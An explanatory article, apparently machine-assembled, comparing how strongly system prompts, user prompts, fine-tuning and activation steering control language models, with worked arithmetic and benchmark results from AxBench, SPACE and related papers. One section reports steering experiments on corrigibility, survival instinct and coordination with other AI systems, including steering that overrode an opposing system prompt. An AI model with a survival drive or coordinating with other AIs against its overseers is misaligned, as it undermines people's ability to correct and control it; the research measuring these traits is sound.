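# How strongly prompts, fine-tuning and activation steering control language model behaviour

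## The four control channels and how their strength is compared

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People can set its behaviour in four main ways, called control channels. A developer can write instructions that come before every conversation (the system prompt). A user can ask for something in the conversation (the user prompt). The company that makes the model can train it further after it has learned to predict text (post-training). Someone with access to the model's internals can alter the numbers passing through it while it runs (activation steering).

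The channels can conflict. A company may train a model to be chatty, while a deployer building a product on it instructs it to be curt. The outcome matters to anyone who relies on written instructions to control a model. Researchers have measured such conflicts in several ways, and their results differ partly because they mean different things by "strength".

### From weights and context to text

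A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the numbers that training has set, often billions of them. Its context is every token so far: the system prompt, the conversation and the part of the reply already written.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes how a language model generates text. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an activation and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and the model's weights determine how much each token counts and what it contributes. A small network called an MLP then transforms the result at each position separately and adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token,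 appends it to the context, and repeats the process.

So there are three places to intervene. Prompts change the context, post-training changes the weights, and steering changes the activations in between.

These channels overlap. Prompt tokens also become activations, which affect later tokens through attention. Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token gives exactly the attention output that an extra prompt token would have given. Their proof covers a single layer with the rest of the context held fixed, so it does not show that prompting and steering are equivalent in a whole model. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) cites a broader result by Dherin and colleagues that prompting, steering and the lighter kinds of fine-tuning can all be represented as low-rank changes to the weights, which take far fewer numbers to describe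 than the weights themselves. On that view, the channels differ more in the size and targeting of the changes they make than in kind.

### System prompts and user prompts

The deployer places the system prompt before the conversation, and some companies call part of it the developer message. The user prompt is whatever the user writes, including any worked examples of the desired answer. Both reach the model as tokens in one sequence, with markers where each begins.

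Any special authority that the system prompt has therefore comes largely from training. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) studied Llama 2 Chat, which its developer had trained to adapt its responses to a system prompt. Some developers also teach models an instruction hierarchy, in which system instructions outrank the user's. When a prompt conflicts with a trained habit, the conflict is partly between two products of training, so "prompting versus training" is a slightly misleading description.

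### What post-training changes

A model trained only to predict text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. For example, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) asked the base version of Llama 3.1 405B to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

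Post-training consists of fine-tuning, which means training the existing weights further. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses. The objective is the same as in the original training, except that the prompt's tokens do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to write answers and not questions. Each update makes the demonstrated token at each position more probable, and the data contains no examples of bad responses.

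Preference training supplies that. For each prompt the data hold a chosen response and a rejected one, and the training compares the two as wholes. In the older recipe, developers first fit a reward model, which gives every response a score r, so that

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

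In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a scorer rates them, and training makes the tokens of well-rated attempts more probable. The scorer can be a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Nobody has to write out the desired response. But training strengthens whatever earns a high score, and Lambert describes a reward model's score as at best a proxy for what people want.

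The amount of computing time used in post-training varies enormously. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on 1,000 examples in ten minutes on two graphics processors (GPUs). According to Lambert, the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1 model took 147,000 GPU-hours. Some variants of post-training need fewer computing resources. The best known, LoRA, learns a small low-rank change and leaves the original weights unchanged.

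### Activation steering, worked once by hand

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", through a model and subtracted one prompt's activations at one layer from the other's. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to the activations of an unrelated prompt shifted the text towards affection. Panickssery and colleagues made the vector less noisy by averaging the differences over many pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters appended, one showing the trait and the other its opposite.

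Write m₊ for the mean activation with the trait and m₋ for the mean without it. The steering vector and the steered activation are

v = m₊ − m₋

h′ = h + a·v

where h is the activation at the chosen layer and a is the steering coefficient. A negative a pushes away from the trait. The weights stay as they were.

Real activations have a thousand or more dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two flattering texts give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two plain texts give (1, 2) and (1, 0). The means are (4, 2) and (1, 1), so the difference between them is v = (3, 1). In the middle of a reply, the model's activation is h = (2, 2). With a = 1 the steered activation is (5, 3), and with a = −1 it is (−1, 1).

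Suppose that later layers use the first number as the degree of flattery and the second as the degree of formality. Steering with a = 1 raises flattery by 3 but also unintentionally raises formality by 1, because the flattering samples happened to be more formal and the subtraction kept that difference too. With a = 4 the activation lands at (14, 6), far from any activation in the samples, and the later layers may turn it into nonsense.

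The strength of steering depends on where the vector is added and for how many tokens, as well as on its coefficient. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token position after the user's prompt. Zhu and Zhu steered only for a short span starting at the prompt's last token. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, with less damage to general ability.

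### Who can use each channel

| Channel | Who can use it | Access needed | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer or deployer | The text ahead of the conversation | While the text stays in the context | Edit or delete the text |
| User prompt | Anyone who can send a message | The conversation | The rest of that conversation | Start a new conversation |
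| Post-training | Whoever holds the weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service | Training data or a reward, and computing power | Every conversation, until someone changes the weights again | Restore a saved copy of the old weights, or detach the LoRA |
| Activation steering | Whoever runs the model in their own code | Reading and writing activations during the run | While the code keeps adding the vector, plus its traces in text already written | Stop adding the vector |

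Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) conclude in *From Weights to Activations* that changes to the weights suit behaviour that should hold everywhere and persist, while steering suits temporary or conditional changes. Prompts suit quick, exploratory changes but are sensitive to phrasing. Steering vectors are also small enough that an operator can store many and switch them on and off. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, give a vector's size as under 10 kilobytes, compared with about 50 megabytes for a compressed form of LoRA.

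Access also limits the evidence. Steering requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers study it on open models, mostly small ones. The models named in the comparisons below have between 2 and 13 billion parameters. It isn't known whether the rankings hold for the far larger commercial systems.

### Shift, conflict and cost

The simplest measure of a channel's strength is how far it shifts the model from its default behaviour, meaning what the model does with no system prompt and no steering. Cui and Chen define the effect of steering as the expected score of the steered model minus that of the unsteered one. Panickssery and colleagues measured corrigibility, here a model's willingness to accept changes to itself, as the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat gave to the corrigible answer over 50 questions. The average was 0.57 by default, 0.79 with a system prompt asking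 for the trait, 0.83 with steering at a coefficient of 1, and 0.93 with both.

A conflict test sets two channels against each other to see which prevails. A system prompt asking for the opposite of corrigibility lowered the corrigibility score only from 0.57 to 0.53 when used alone. Steering towards corrigibility gave a score of 0.83 alone but 0.59 with that prompt in place, a drop of 0.24. The shift a channel produces alone is evidently a poor guide to its strength in conflict with another channel.

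No channel is strongest in every comparison. For the tendency to coordinate with other AI systems, the opposing prompt gave no protection against steering, which raised the score from 0.22 to 0.39 without the prompt and to 0.43 with it. Panickssery and colleagues also tested steering against fine-tuning in the 7B model, with GPT-4 rating free-form answers on a ten-point scale. Fine-tuning against a survival instinct lowered the score from 4.75 to zero, and steering the other way left it at zero. Fine-tuning against short-sighted choices lowered the score from 1.65 to 0.92, but steering the other way raised it to 6.00. They did not tune their fine-tuning settings and could not search all possible prompts, so these results compare only particular attempts at each method.

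Cost is the remaining test, since a channel that produces the trait and ruins the answer has not given much control. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with prompting, LoRA and full supervised fine-tuning among them. A judge model scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each response expressed a target concept, and separately how well it still addressed the question. Here are three of the methods on the smaller model, with English prompts and 50 concepts:

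| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| System-style prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| A-PSR (steering) | 1.31 | 0.48 |

A-PSR is a learned form of steering that Heyman and Vandeputte designed to imitate what prompts do to activations. It ranks first by shift and the prompt ranks last, but the order is exactly reversed when they are ranked by loss of relevance. Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, including losses in fluency, mathematics and safety, and found no steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt without also having worse side effects on average. The average gives each side effect equal weight. Some steering methods did better than the prompt on individual measures, so a deployer who cares about only one of those measures could reasonably choose steering.

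### A channel that was barely tried looks weak

All of these tests have the same weakness. Suppose a model agrees with users' mistaken claims in 50% of conversations. Adding "Please be accurate" to the system prompt lowers the rate to 47%, and fine-tuning the model on 5,000 corrected answers, without that prompt, lowers it to 20%. The team running the tests reports that training is ten times as strong as prompting, because training lowered the rate by 30 points and the prompt lowered it by 3.

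A second team takes the same model and writes a two-page system prompt with eight worked examples of polite correction, which reduces the rate to 18%. Its fine-tuning run uses 40 examples and brings the rate to 46%. By these figures, the prompt is eight times as strong as training. Both teams' arithmetic is correct, but each applied one channel weakly and the other strongly, and no common unit exists for comparing a page of instructions with a thousand training examples.

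Steering at least has an adjustable strength, the coefficient, but its effects are still hard to compare. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, varied the coefficient from 1 to 20 across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. Expression of the trait generally rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Testing only the lowest or only the highest coefficients could therefore make steering look weak. Coefficients from different papers are not comparable either, because a longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same coefficient.

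The measured side effects depend just as much on the range of strengths tested. Cui and Chen used an automatic search to choose strengths between 0.25 and 32. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by an average of 21 points for vectors built to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and by 13 for vectors built to increase truthfulness. They traced the losses to settings as high as 32 and 8, and when they capped the strength at 5, the average loss over both tasks fell to 9%. They recommend a strength of about 1. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small because they found that large ones degraded the text, so their scores show what steering can do within a quality limit they chose.

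The comparison also depends on which behaviours are tested. Bas and Novak found steering slightly ahead of prompting the same model for personality traits, at 90.8 against 87.9 on a 100-point scale. Steering was far behind for impersonating public figures, at 51.4 against 89.1, perhaps because a vector can amplify a disposition but cannot easily supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering similarly matched or beat prompting for the broadest descriptions of a behaviour but fell well behind as the requests became more specific.

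### The claim that post-training dominates

A common view is that post-training tends to have much more influence than the other channels, so that much of a trained habit persists even when an instruction conflicts with it. This is plausible because training affects every conversation without anyone having to ask, and it also shapes how much weight the model gives to instructions. A more exact reason comes from a calculation in log-odds, a scale on which separate pieces of evidence add up.

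The figures above give the claim only mixed support. Fine-tuning suppressed the survival instinct so strongly that steering could not restore it, but steering could override fine-tuning on short-sighted choices. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, LoRA made the model express the concept only slightly more than a prompt did, and reduced relevance nearly three times as much.

The claim that training influences behaviour more than prompting can mean two things. It can describe models as companies ship them, with months of post-training and a page or two of instructions. In that case it could be true simply because companies put far more effort into training. It can also mean that training would still have more influence if people put comparable effort into the prompt, which is much harder to show.

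## Making a model bring up a given subject: prompting, fine-tuning and steering on one test

Giving prompting, fine-tuning and steering the same task, with only modest preparation for each, is a fairer test than comparing shipped models. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses an odd but easily scored task in which the model must bring up a given subject while answering an unrelated request. If the subject is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user asks for a soup recipe, a good reply contains a usable recipe and mentions the bridge.

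### The task and its scoring

Wu and colleagues call the subjects concepts. They took them from a public list of short descriptions that language models had written for features inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models. They drew 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model. Some concepts are everyday subjects, and others are technical, such as program code with syntax errors.

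Each concept had 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini answered an instruction and worked the concept into its answer. The other half contained the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. Fine-tuning used only the 72 examples containing the concept, and each concept had its own training run. Most steering methods used both halves because they need to contrast answers with and without the concept. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept, and the team placed that prompt before the user's instruction.

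The test used ten general instructions per concept and replies of up to 128 tokens. Steering, unlike prompting, had a coefficient to tune. The team tried 14 values, picked the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and reported the scores on the other five.

A judge model then gave each reply three scores of 0, 1 or 2: one for how well it brought in the concept (c), one for how closely it related to the instruction (i), and one for fluency (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean,

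overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which counts as zero if any of the three is zero. A reply that gives a good recipe but only hints at the bridge might score c = 1, i = 2 and f = 2. Its overall score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. Now suppose that strong steering makes the model write three fluent paragraphs about the bridge and nothing about soup, so that c = 2, i = 0 and f = 2. The ordinary average would be 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0, because 1/i grows without limit as i approaches zero. Even a relevance score of 0.01, if the judge could give one, would leave an overall score of about 0.03.

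Because of the zero rule, two methods can have the same average but differ in ways that would probably matter a good deal to a deployer. A method that produces perfect replies half the time and ignores the concept the other half averages 1.0, as does one that scores 1 on every criterion in every reply.

On this task, the judge was moderately reliable, about as reliable as a human rater. Five people each rated 30 steered replies. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's, according to Yang and colleagues, who reused the same judge.

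### Prompting came first

Here are the main results, averaged over the two layers of each model:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| DiffMean | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

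DiffMean is the subtraction of means worked through earlier. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detecting and producing the concept. Five other steering methods scored below 0.16.

Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning because it learns from examples with the usual training objective. But it changes activations and leaves the weights alone, so Yang and colleagues count it as steering. If LoReFT is steering, a steering method ranks second to prompting, and the order "prompting, then fine-tuning, then steering" is not quite right.

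The result also depends on the model, which the averages don't show. On the smaller model, prompting, LoReFT and full fine-tuning score nearly the same. Most of prompting's lead comes from the larger model, where its score rises by half while LoRA's falls slightly. Wu and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning on the larger model and had the resources to run it on only 20 concepts, so its average of 0.676 should not be compared with prompting's 0.894. Prompting had the highest average, but it was still less than half of the available 2 points.

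Still, in this direct comparison, a paragraph of instructions did at least as well as changing the weights. If post-training dominated simply because changing weights is a more powerful intervention, the fine-tuned models should have done better than the prompted ones.

### Whether the training sets were too small

Seventy-two examples is very little. Yang and colleagues repeated the AxBench design with new training data and found that LoRA worked much better with more examples. With 24 labelled examples per concept, it raised the overall score by 0.39 on the smaller model and 0.09 on the larger one. With 144, it raised the score by 0.80 and 0.69, respectively.

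The two runs used different test instructions and sampled the replies differently, which could explain part of the change. Prompting offers a rough check because it needs no training examples. Its gain barely changed between the runs, from 0.79 to 0.84 on the smaller model and from 1.06 to 1.03 on the larger. Most of LoRA's improvement therefore probably comes from the extra data. That improvement nearly closed the gap on the smaller model and reduced it from 0.97 to 0.34 on the larger.

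There is some evidence the other way. When Wu and colleagues varied the training set for ReFT-r1 from 6 to 144 examples, performance levelled off. However, ReFT-r1 learns only one vector, so it can make little use of more data, and they ran this check on only ten concepts. Neither team tested thousands of examples, which might let fine-tuning outperform a prompt.

The fine-tuning was also modest in that Yang and colleagues let LoRA change only one component in each of four layers, out of 26 layers in the smaller model and 42 in the larger. The training objective matters too. *Steer Like the LLM* lists later AxBench results for LoRA trained with RePS, a method that learns from preferences between replies. This version of LoRA scored 0.793 on the smaller model, ahead of the prompt's 0.731 on the same concepts, but only 0.631 on the larger model, against 1.075 for the prompt.

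So better training can plausibly eliminate prompting's lead on the smaller model. The lead on the larger model is harder to attribute to poor training, because more data narrowed it but left it large, and changing the training objective hardly helped.

### Nothing in the test pushes back

AxBench also doesn't test whether a prompt can make a model discuss a subject it was trained to avoid. Nobody had trained Gemma to avoid the Golden Gate Bridge, and most of the other concepts in the benchmark are just as innocuous.

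Both Gemma models had already been post-trained to follow instructions, and Yang and colleagues suggest that prompting does well because it draws on this ability. If they are right, the test compares a small amount of new training with a prompt that relies on a large amount of earlier training. This would also fit the rise in prompting's score with model size, though two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

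So AxBench is good evidence against the claim that even a little fine-tuning has more effect than a well-made prompt. It provides almost no evidence about whether a trained habit persists when the model is told to drop it. Testing that would require training the model to avoid mentioning the bridge and then asking it to talk about the bridge.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Wu and colleagues designed their test partly to evaluate sparse autoencoders, a popular source of steering vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few directions from many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction represents a recognisable concept. A language model labels the directions, and an operator steers by adding the direction whose label matches the desired concept.

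AxBench took its concepts from these same labels, which should have favoured the method, but the method scored 0.165, well behind DiffMean. In the rerun by Yang and colleagues, it raised the overall score by less than 0.1 on each model.

Wu and colleagues concede that automatic labelling explains at least part of the autoencoders' poor result, because the labels tend to capture individual words and miss broader ideas. For the smaller model, they also had to use autoencoders built for the version of Gemma without post-training, since no others were available.

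Wu and colleagues tried one fix, ignoring the labels and choosing the direction that best detected the concept in the training examples. Its average was slightly lower, at 0.157. A direction can respond reliably to text about bridges without causing the model to write about bridges. The fix selected directions by what activates them, so it did not test whether selecting them by their effect on the output would work better. Sparse autoencoders have had successes on narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that sparse autoencoders gave the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in code.

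### Broad targets and exact wording

Bringing up a subject is a loose request, since countless replies would satisfy it. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tests what happens as the request tightens. It covers personality, sentiment and language features, with eight targets at each of three levels of detail. In one series, the model must first sound autonomous, then present its decisions as its own choices, and finally use the word "self-authored". The scoring follows AxBench, but on a scale from 0 to 4. On Gemma-2-9B the averages were:

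| Method | Broad targets | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1.67 | 0.05 |
| DiffMean | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 2.94 | 1.72 |
| Prompt | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |

PCA uses the direction along which the activations of the positive examples vary most. RePS here trains a steering vector rather than a LoRA. The separate domain scores in the same paper average slightly higher than these figures but show the same pattern.

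When the target was exact wording, DiffMean did little better than no steering. It scored 0.14, 0.05 and 0.08 in the three domains, compared with 0.15, 0.06 and 0.00 for the unsteered model. Pushing towards enthusiasm at every token makes some sense, because enthusiasm can run through a whole reply, but the word "hooray", one of the exact targets for sentiment, belongs in only one or two places. The averaging may add to the problem, because the paired training answers share most of their words and the difference between their mean activations may contain very little information about the target word.

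Steering beat prompting in some cases. For personality targets at the middle level on Gemma, RePS scored 3.48 and prompting scored 3.21. Adding three worked examples to the prompts improved their average score from about 2.9 to 3.2 on Qwen-2.5-7B and to 3.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, but made little difference on Gemma. The paper did not test fine-tuning.

### What a prompt does at each token

The failure on exact wording suggests that adding the same vector everywhere imitates an instruction poorly. Heyman and Vandeputte checked this in *Steer Like the LLM* by measuring how an instruction changes activations.

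They had a model write a reply with the steering prompt in place, then ran the same reply through the model without that prompt and subtracted one set of activations from the other. Because the reply is identical in both runs, the difference at each token is the prompt's effect on the activations there. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a prompt asking for flattery, this effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. It was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could either have turned towards flattering the user or not.

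The prompt's effect also varied by layer. In some layers it had almost no effect after the first few tokens of the user's question, while in others it affected much of the text.

The reason is that a prompt stays in the context, and attention lets each new token draw on it by an amount that depends on that token's own activation. The instruction to flatter therefore has little effect in the middle of a fixed phrase but can determine what comes next at the start of a sentence. A steering vector with a constant coefficient pushes just as hard in the middle of a word as at the start of a judgement. Raising the coefficient enough to work where it matters also increases the push on every other token. This fits a result from AxBench, where raising the coefficient steadily lowered relevance for every steering method.

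When Heyman and Vandeputte added a constant steering vector at one layer, the activations there moved further from those produced by the prompt. Later layers partly corrected this.

### Learning how hard to push

Their remedy, Prompt Steering Replacement, keeps the single direction but computes its strength separately for every token:

h′ = h + a·λ(h)·v, where λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Here h, a and v are the activation, coefficient and steering vector as before. Training sets the vector w and the number b, and w·h means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the earlier example, v = (3, 1). If w = (1, −1), b = −1 and a = 1, then for a token with activation (2, 2), w·h + b = 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so λ is 0 and the activation doesn't change. For a token with activation (4, 1), w·h + b = 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the method adds twice the steering vector and the activation becomes (10,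 3). Constant steering would have added (3, 1) to both activations.

Training uses only replies in which the prompt worked, so the method can in principle do better than the prompt does on average. In the main version, training adjusts the vector and the strengths to bring the activations without the prompt as close as possible to those with it. Heyman and Vandeputte built one version that acts at a single layer and another, A-PSR, that acts at every layer.

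The clearest test of the idea is on formatting instructions, such as writing without commas or entirely in lower case. These come from IFEval, a benchmark that checks compliance with a script, so no judge model has to decide whether the model complied. The figures are percentages of replies that complied, and all three steering methods here learned by making the desired replies more probable:

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma-2-9B |
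|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction, no steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Strength set per token, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Strength set per token, all layers | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |

The second and third rows differ mainly in whether the steering strength can vary between tokens. On three of the four models, a constant strength had almost no effect, while a variable one raised compliance to 55% or more.

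Steering can also work well without varying the strength. A constant vector at every layer, with the directions learned jointly, reached 69.2% on Mistral, beating the prompt and every other steering method tried on that model without a prompt. For three personality traits on Llama-3.2-3B, at the same coherence as prompting, constant vectors at all layers scored 95.8 out of 100, against 92.5 for A-PSR and 91.5 for the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte think that later layers can redistribute a constant vector's effect to the right tokens. The weakness comes mostly from the common method of adding one fixed vector at one layer.

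Zhu and Zhu instead steered the model successfully at only a single token. If a prompt has much of its effect at a few decisive points, steering at the start of the reply may be enough to set its direction, because the model then continues from its own text.

Prompting kept a clear lead on Gemma-2-9B and a narrower one on Phi-3 mini, partly because five of the twelve kinds of formatting instruction contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections. A single vector for "use sections" cannot convey how many the user wants. Without those five kinds, A-PSR beat prompting on three of the four models. For some other instructions, training barely brought the activations closer to those the prompt produces, which suggests that one direction isn't enough to represent these instructions. According to the published summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions but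 not whole system prompts, so it could not yet replace the standing instructions of a commercial product.

Adding single-layer steering to a prompt raised compliance from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3 mini and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral. Coherence fell by 2 points out of 100 on Phi-3 mini and by 6 on Mistral.

### The price of a stronger push

With A-PSR, steering overtook prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. But AxBench measures only two kinds of damage to a model's output, irrelevance and poor fluency, so it can miss others.

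Yang and colleagues set out to fill this gap with 15 metrics. The first measures how clearly a reply expresses the concept. Eleven more track side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The last three cover transfer to other languages, the number of training examples a method needs, and its sensitivity to the choice of examples.

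These are their results for the larger Gemma model with 50 concepts and English instructions. Every figure is a change from the unsteered model on a scale of 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
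| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Full supervised fine-tuning (15 concepts) | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |

The written prompt scored better than both kinds of fine-tuning in every column for the larger model, but LoRA made the smaller model express the concept slightly more than the prompt did.

The two prompts differ from each other as much as some of the channels do. The fixed sentence tells the model to include the concept even where it makes no sense. With it, the larger model expressed the concept more strongly than with the subtler prompt but lost 13 times as much relevance. The smaller model expressed the concept less strongly with the fixed sentence and also lost more relevance. The strength of prompting therefore depends on which prompt is used and on which model.

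A-PSR has the best overall score in the table, as it did on AxBench. But when all eleven side effects are counted, A-PSR at its chosen strength worsened them by an average of 12% of their possible range on the larger model and 11% on the smaller. So the result given earlier also applies to A-PSR, which expresses the concept more strongly than the written prompt but does more damage on average.

An equal-weight average is questionable because few deployers care equally about mathematics and social bias. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat the prompt on both concept expression and weighted side effects under each set. When every combination of weights was equally likely, the prompt was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of draws on both models. When the weights fell mostly on a few metrics, it was unbeaten in 89% of draws on the smaller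 model and 92% on the larger. The finding is solid, but it means only that no tested method was better than the prompt in both respects at once.

The side effects depend on the direction of the push, not only on how much it disturbs the model. Some weak pushes slightly improved the model's score on general knowledge, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A vector extracted for one concept apparently includes other things too, much as the flattery vector in the earlier example included formality.

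Yang and colleagues trained every method in English and also tested it on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, the written prompt kept all of its overall gain in the other languages, while LoRA kept 92%, full fine-tuning 68% and DiffMean 46%. DiffMean brought up the concept as often as it did in English, but its loss of relevance more than doubled, from 0.27 to 0.61. The methods differed much less on the larger model, where the prompt kept 95%, LoRA 94%, DiffMean 88% and full fine-tuning 83%.

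## A trained preference against an opposite instruction

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an instruction conflicts with a trained preference, which AxBench does not test. They trained models towards one style of decision, told them to decide in the opposite style, and measured how much of the trained preference remained.

### Training models towards "Thinking" or "Feeling"

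Their benchmark, SPACE, uses two categories from the Myers-Briggs personality questionnaire. "Thinking" means deciding by logic and consistency, and "Feeling" means deciding by personal values and concern for other people. Liu and colleagues use the pair as a convenient contrast and don't claim that models have a human psychology.

The experiment used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, which their developers had already post-trained. The training data held 12,159 pairs of replies, with each pair answering the same instruction in the two styles. DPO on these pairs produced two variants of each model, one trained to prefer each style. The competing prompt was two fixed sentences placed before each task. The Thinking version told the model to decide by "objective logic and consistency", to apply this silently and to keep to the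 required answer format.

Liu and colleagues tested 18 tasks, such as interpreting indirect answers, choosing between lotteries, picking a travel route and haggling over a price. For each task, they tracked how often the model gave one particular answer, such as choosing the faster but more expensive route. They then prompted each trained variant to do the opposite of what it was trained to do. In 102 of 138 comparisons (73.9%), the variant still differed from the original model in the direction of its training, or at least not in the opposite direction. They call these shifts retained. In the other 36 (26.1%), the shift reversed.

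### What "retained" means

Write p for how often a model gives the tracked answer. Liu and colleagues compare two differences:

training shift = p(trained, no prompt) − p(original, no prompt)

combined shift = p(trained, opposite prompt) − p(original, no prompt)

A result counts as reversed if one difference is positive and the other negative, and as retained in every other case.

One of their tasks shows that this rule ignores the size of the prompt's effect. The model has seen one payout from one gambling machine and three from another, and must choose which to play. The original Llama 3.2 3B chose the less-observed machine in 74.3% of cases, while the Feeling variant did so in 31.3%. Adding the Thinking prompt raised the Feeling variant's rate by 35 percentage points, to 66.3%, but the shift still counts as retained because that rate is below 74.3%.

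The rule also compares a model that has a prompt with one that has none. A fairer comparison gives both models the same prompt:

residue = p(trained, opposite prompt) − p(original, opposite prompt)

With the Thinking prompt, the original model chose the less-observed machine in 78.6% of cases, so a 12.3-point difference from training remained. Without any prompt, the difference was 43 points, so the instruction removed about 70% of it. The same instruction moved the original model by only 4 points, so its strength can't be given as a single number, even for one model and one task.

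Retention and residue can disagree completely, as some of the other comparisons show. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the size of the gap between the two models when both have the prompt:

| Model, trained preference and tracked answer | Original | Trained | Original with opposite prompt | Trained with opposite prompt | Liu and colleagues' verdict | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
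| Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling: less-observed machine | 74.3 | 31.3 | 78.6 | 66.3 | Retained | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling: faster route | 31.9 | 0.5 | 100 | 10.5 | Retained | 89.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thinking: riskier lottery | 54.5 | 50.7 | 23.0 | 23.0 | Retained | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Feeling: faster route | 95.7 | 71.4 | 100 | 100 | Reversed | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Feeling: quitting a negotiation | 85.2 | 99.7 | 4.3 | 84.1 | Reversed | 79.8 |

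With the Thinking prompt, the original Qwen model almost never quit the negotiation, but the Feeling variant still quit in 84.1% of cases. This counts as a reversal only because 84.1% is slightly lower than 85.2%. The lottery result counts as retained, even though both models had the same rate when given the prompt.

The 73.9% figure looks more impressive than it is for two other reasons. Liu and colleagues count a shift of zero as retained, and training had not changed the tracked answer in 24 of the 138 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, took the faster route every time, whatever its training or prompt.

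In about 40% of the comparisons in which training had some effect, the "opposite" prompt also pushed the original model the same way as the training had. On the lotteries, for example, the Thinking prompt and the Feeling prompt both cut the original Llama 3.2 3B's riskier choices from 54.5% to about 23%. The prompt alone pushed against the training in only 66 comparisons. According to the published figures, the short instruction reversed the trained direction in 35 of these, and the trained direction held in the other 31.

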